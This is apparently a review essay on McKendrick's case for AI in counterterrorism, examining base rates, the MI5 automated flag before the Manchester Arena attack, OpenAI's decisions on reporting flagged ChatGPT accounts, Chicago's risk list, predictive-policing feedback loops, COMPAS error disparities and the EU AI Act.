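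McKendrick thinks human oversight can reduce the risk of deception in some tasks, depending on how well operators are trained and how the system presents its results. But staff don't have time to recheck millions of records. The German unit has 100 staff, so its 247,042 cases in 2025 came to about 11 per person per working day. If the software had flagged 1 per cent of passengers, each person would have had about 80 cases per working day.

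More staff would not solve the problem, because officers review only the passengers the software flags. They can correct false positives, but they never look at the other 176 million or so passengers, who include anyone who has deceived the system.

### US visa vetting

In 2017 the US immigration agency ICE sought software that would search the internet, including social media, and predict which visa applicants would commit crimes or acts of terrorism. A group of 54 experts in computing and related fields warned that no existing method could do this reliably. ICE abandoned the plan in 2018 because, according to McKendrick, no such product was available to buy.

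In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department was starting "Catch and Revoke", a programme that would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas and other groups the US lists as terrorist. In June 2025 the department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public so that officials could examine them. Neither the Axios report nor the department's announcement gave an error rate.

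As Axios described it, the programme matches speech and does not predict violence. US law allows the government to refuse a visa to someone who endorses terrorist activity, so officials need not show that the applicant is dangerous. The programme's accuracy would depend on whether a post means what the software takes it to mean, which is hard to judge when someone is quoting, joking or reporting news. Even without such mistakes, it would not identify attackers, because people can voice support for a violent group without joining an attack.

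Better accuracy would not settle the legal dispute either. In September 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by targeting non-citizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian views. The judge objected to targeting people for those views, however accurately officials identified them.

To learn whether such posts predict violence, the government would have to compare the later behavior of people who made them and people who did not. Visa refusals make this difficult because officials cannot observe whether an applicant they turned away would have attacked anyone in the United States, so they never learn which refusals were false positives.

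## From a risk score to a decision: Manchester, Chicago and predictive policing

In 2017 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, held records on more than 20,000 closed subjects of interest, people it had stopped investigating as possible threats. An automated search of those records flagged Salman Abedi for review. On 22 May, before the meeting to discuss him, he killed 22 people with a bomb at the Manchester Arena.

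### Manchester: a correct flag and no decision

McKendrick mentions the case in a footnote, as evidence that algorithms already help to prioritise suspects. David Anderson, the barrister who assessed the internal reviews by MI5 and the police, calls the search a "data-washing exercise" in *Attacks in London and Manchester* (Anderson, 2017). He says it put Abedi among a small number of people who merited further examination. Sir John Saunders, the retired judge who chaired the public inquiry, reports in *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 3* (Saunders, 2023) that the process was code-named CLEMATIS and flagged Abedi because his circumstances met one of its predetermined triggers. MI5 noted this on 3 March, along with a significant number of other names. It then checked whether to pass him to a second process, DAFFODIL, and set the meeting to consider this for 31 May, 89 days after the flag and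 nine days after the attack.

A predetermined trigger is more like the written rules used in passenger screening than like SKYNET's random forest. The case is therefore evidence for using computers to sift old records, but not for machine learning in particular.

The search's performance is also hard to judge because neither report gives the number of people flagged. Two closed subjects, Abedi and Khalid Masood, carried out attacks that spring. Masood killed five people at Westminster in March. With about one attacker per 10,000 closed subjects, a search that flagged 1 per cent of closed subjects would have produced about 200 names, at most two of them attackers. Anderson found that MI5 did not detect Masood's return to extremism at all.

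An earlier meeting probably would not have changed anything. DAFFODIL had flagged Abedi using information that MI5's investigators had already considered, so it would only have given that information a "fresh pair of eyes", and MI5 might not have referred him for further investigation. Saunders concluded that the delay was "not a missed opportunity". He still thought the tool was useful because it had correctly identified someone worth another look, and he urged MI5 to invest in it.

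Saunders did think MI5 had missed an opportunity in its handling of two pieces of intelligence that it received in the months before the attack. Anderson had reported that MI5 thought at the time that they concerned innocent activity or ordinary crime. Saunders questioned the officers in closed hearings and found this account inaccurate, because they had considered a possible link to terrorism. One officer should have reported the second piece on the same day but did not. Because of the delay, MI5 missed the chance to take an investigative step, which Saunders does not describe publicly. That step might have led officers to follow Abedi to the car where he kept the explosive.

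The reports differ on whether MI5 could have stopped him:

- MI5's own review judged that, even if it had reopened its investigation in early 2017, it would probably not have uncovered the plot in time.
- Anderson offered no view on that judgement and stressed how uncertain any answer must be, though he wrote that MI5 and the police could have succeeded "had the cards fallen differently".
- Saunders could not say that the missed step would probably have prevented the attack, but found a "material possibility" that MI5 had missed opportunities to intervene.

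Close investigation does not remove the uncertainty either. MI5 had investigated Khuram Butt for almost two years after receiving information that he aspired to carry out an attack. In September 2015 it rated him a medium risk, with strong intent but weak capability. On 15 May 2017 it reassessed him as "unresolved", which meant that it needed more intelligence. Nineteen days later he and two other men killed eight people at London Bridge, in an attack MI5 did not know was coming.

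Flagging more people can also weaken security. By November 2021 MI5 had more than 40,000 closed subjects, so flagging the same 1 per cent would produce 400 names. Anderson pointed out that processing extra leads would take staff from other work, perhaps from priority investigations, and he did not feel able to judge whether that was worthwhile. Most of the people behind the 20 Islamist plots that the authorities had foiled since 2013 were already under active investigation. Taking investigators off such cases to check false positives could let an attack through. McKendrick focuses mainly on what false positives mean for privacy and human scrutiny, rather than on this security risk.

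### When a company holds the warning

In May 2013 two men killed the soldier Lee Rigby in London. A social media platform that used AI, among other methods, to find accounts associated with terrorism had closed 11 accounts linked to one of them. One account contained an exchange that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee considered the single piece of evidence that could have prevented the attack, but the authorities did not receive it in time. McKendrick suggests that common validation standards would build trust and so improve information sharing. Such standards may help, but even a well-validated model only finds the account, and someone must still decide which accounts to report and to whom.

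OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said that its automated system had flagged a ChatGPT account for human review and that the company then closed the account. Staff considered referring it to the police, as CP24 (2026) reported, but decided against it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to The Standard. The reports do not describe this school shooting as terrorism, but the company had to make the same kind of judgement.

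Unlike at Manchester, reviewers did look at the case in time, but they judged it below the threshold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since apologised for not alerting the police, DW reported. The company says it would refer the same account to police if it found it today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. Closing the first account had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT, because the attacker had a second one.

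Lawsuits claim that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, but OpenAI denies this, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR. British Columbia is also suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

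OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The number alone cannot show whether the company is now better at choosing whom to report or is just reporting more people. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many users staff reviewed and how many referrals the police found to be serious. Staff time is also limited. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

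One referral worked roughly as McKendrick would want, with the flag prompting people to investigate. *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (IT之家, 2026) relays a USA Today report about a Florida man who described to ChatGPT a plan to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and local police then visited the woman, who had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him. These messages were evidence independent of the chat logs. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written death threats, and received eight years' probation. Nobody will find out whether he would have carried out the plan, because a successful intervention prevents the prediction from being tested.

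### Chicago: a list without a plan

In 2013 the Chicago Police Department tried a list of 426 people whom a model rated at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. The model relied on arrest records, especially on whether a person had been arrested with someone who was later murdered. Police commanders received the names and were supposed to arrange preventive action.

RAND researchers Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). They matched people on the list with similar people who were not on it and compared what happened to each group. They also checked whether the city's homicide trend changed, interviewed police leaders and observed management meetings. People on the list were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a homicide or shooting, but they were more likely to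 be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects in shootings.

McKendrick concludes from this evaluation that the interventions were poor, and notes that it did not focus on the quality of the predictions. She is right about the interventions. Commanders had little guidance on what to do with the names, and the list mixed likely victims with likely offenders, who need different help.

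The predictions were weak too. Of the 405 people killed in Chicago in the year from March 2013, three were on the list, so even protecting everyone listed would have missed more than 99 per cent of the victims. Three deaths among the 426 people listed is still about 47 times the average rate in a city of 2.7 million. But that comparison makes the model look better than it was, because young men with arrest records in violent districts are at far higher risk than the average resident. Three deaths are also too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

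The police later extended the scoring to hundreds of thousands of people and ended the programme in November 2019. In January 2020 the city's inspector general criticised unreliable scores, poor training and weak control over who could see the data. The scores also counted arrests that never led to a conviction.

### Feedback loops

PredPol was a commercial program that marked small areas where crime was likely, using the same "aftershock" idea as the basic models of terrorist attacks. McKendrick notes that it could make an area look like a crime hotspot by directing police attention there. Danielle Ensign and colleagues explained how this happens in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018).

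They modelled the process as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two districts. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes a patrol in that district more likely the next day. Suppose a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a crime in one district and 11 per cent in the other. A fair allocation would be close to half and half, but in the long run nearly all patrols go to the second district. The police stop collecting evidence about the first, so they don't get the data they would need to correct the mistake.

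The loop depends on crimes that police discover by being present. Reports from residents weaken it, since people report burglaries regardless of where police patrol, but Ensign and colleagues found that such reports do not eliminate it. To correct for the loop, they give less weight to crimes that police discover in districts they patrol often.

Data on terrorism includes both events that come to light on their own and offences found mainly by investigators. An attack becomes public whether or not anyone was watching the attacker, so it provides an independent check on the model. But attacks are rare, and a model of individuals would also have to learn from lesser offences, such as fundraising or planning to travel to a war zone, which come to light largely through investigation. If a service investigates the people a model flags and trains the next version on what it finds, that version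 will partly reflect where the service has looked. Arrests in Chicago carry the same risk. If the police had counted arrests for shootings as proof that the list was accurate, officers who used the list to find suspects would have made it look more accurate.

### Unequal errors and tests by the seller

COMPAS is a program that scores the risk that a US defendant will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica, a news organisation, checked COMPAS scores from a Florida county against whether defendants reoffended within two years of being scored. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23 per cent of white defendants. McKendrick cites this as a failure that more thorough validation before use could have avoided.

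Validation would have revealed the gap, but could not simply have closed it. The company behind COMPAS replied that a higher-risk score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups, and both findings can be true. Take two invented groups of 1,000 people, with 500 reoffenders in the first and 250 in the second, and a model with 60 per cent recall and 60 per cent precision for each:

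| | Reoffenders found | People wrongly flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 300 | 200 of 500 | 40% |
| Second group | 150 | 100 of 750 | 13% |

When base rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise all three measures, so someone has to choose which kind of fairness matters most. The base rates may also be wrong, because official records show whom the police arrested rather than everyone who committed a crime.

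McKendrick's demand for tests on subgroups is harder to meet in counterterrorism. An agency can compare a model's false-positive rates between ethnic or religious groups, but it has too few known cases to compare recall, the share of terrorists the model finds in each group.

Another reason for doubt is that sellers test their own products. PredPol's best-known evidence came from *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), which founders of the company wrote with other researchers. In trials in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent, they found that the model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. The trials were serious, and nothing shows that the results are wrong, but a police force choosing a product needs a test by someone with no stake in the sale. Secrecy makes an independent test harder to arrange in counterterrorism.

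The successes of predictive policing transfer less well to counterterrorism than its problems do. Burglaries are frequent and cluster in time and place, so a police force can test a forecast within weeks. According to Hollywood, the patterns behind such crimes are also fairly simple. Terrorist attacks are too rare for a quick test, and their planners change methods. Errors also have different consequences, since a patrol sent to a quiet street wastes an hour, whereas wrongly flagging a person can lead to surveillance or arrest.

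### Regulation or prohibition

McKendrick would let agencies use models that pass validation and would withdraw the data from models that fail. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan doubt that better validation is enough. Their paper *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) examines systems that predict a person's future and use the prediction to make a decision about that person. It argues that such systems share flaws that technical improvements cannot fully fix, and that these flaws undermine the claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency used to justify the systems.

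The first flaw Wang and colleagues identify is that a good prediction does not necessarily lead to a good decision. A model estimates what will happen to people, but the authorities need to know what would change if they acted. In Chicago, even a perfect list of future victims would not have told commanders how to protect them. Wang and colleagues also argue that models often predict a convenient substitute, such as arrest instead of crime, and that many social outcomes cannot be predicted accurately.

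This argument against McKendrick is strongest where a score leads directly to a restriction, and weaker for a case like Manchester. MI5 could not investigate 20,000 people, so it had to choose among them, and an officer who chooses from a file is also predicting. Banning the automated search would leave the officers' predictions in place, with errors that are harder to measure. McKendrick's position still requires evidence that the search chooses better than officers do, and one correct flag is not enough to show that.

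Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. The ban also generally does not cover forecasts about places, such as PredPol's.

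The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. An intelligence service in an EU country could therefore score the whole population from personal traits without breaching the Act, though other laws on privacy and surveillance would still limit it. A police force that used the same model for ordinary crime would not be exempt. For much of the terrorism prediction McKendrick writes about, the Act imposes neither the ban critics want nor the validation she asks for.

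The Act does not apply in Britain, where the government has encouraged prediction. In August 2025 it announced plans for an interactive map, due by 2030, to show where crime is likely to happen. Amnesty International had called for a ban that February in *Automated Racism*, which reported that almost three-quarters of UK police forces had used some form of predictive policing. Most of these forces had used systems that predict where crime will happen, and 11 had used systems that predict the behaviour of individuals.
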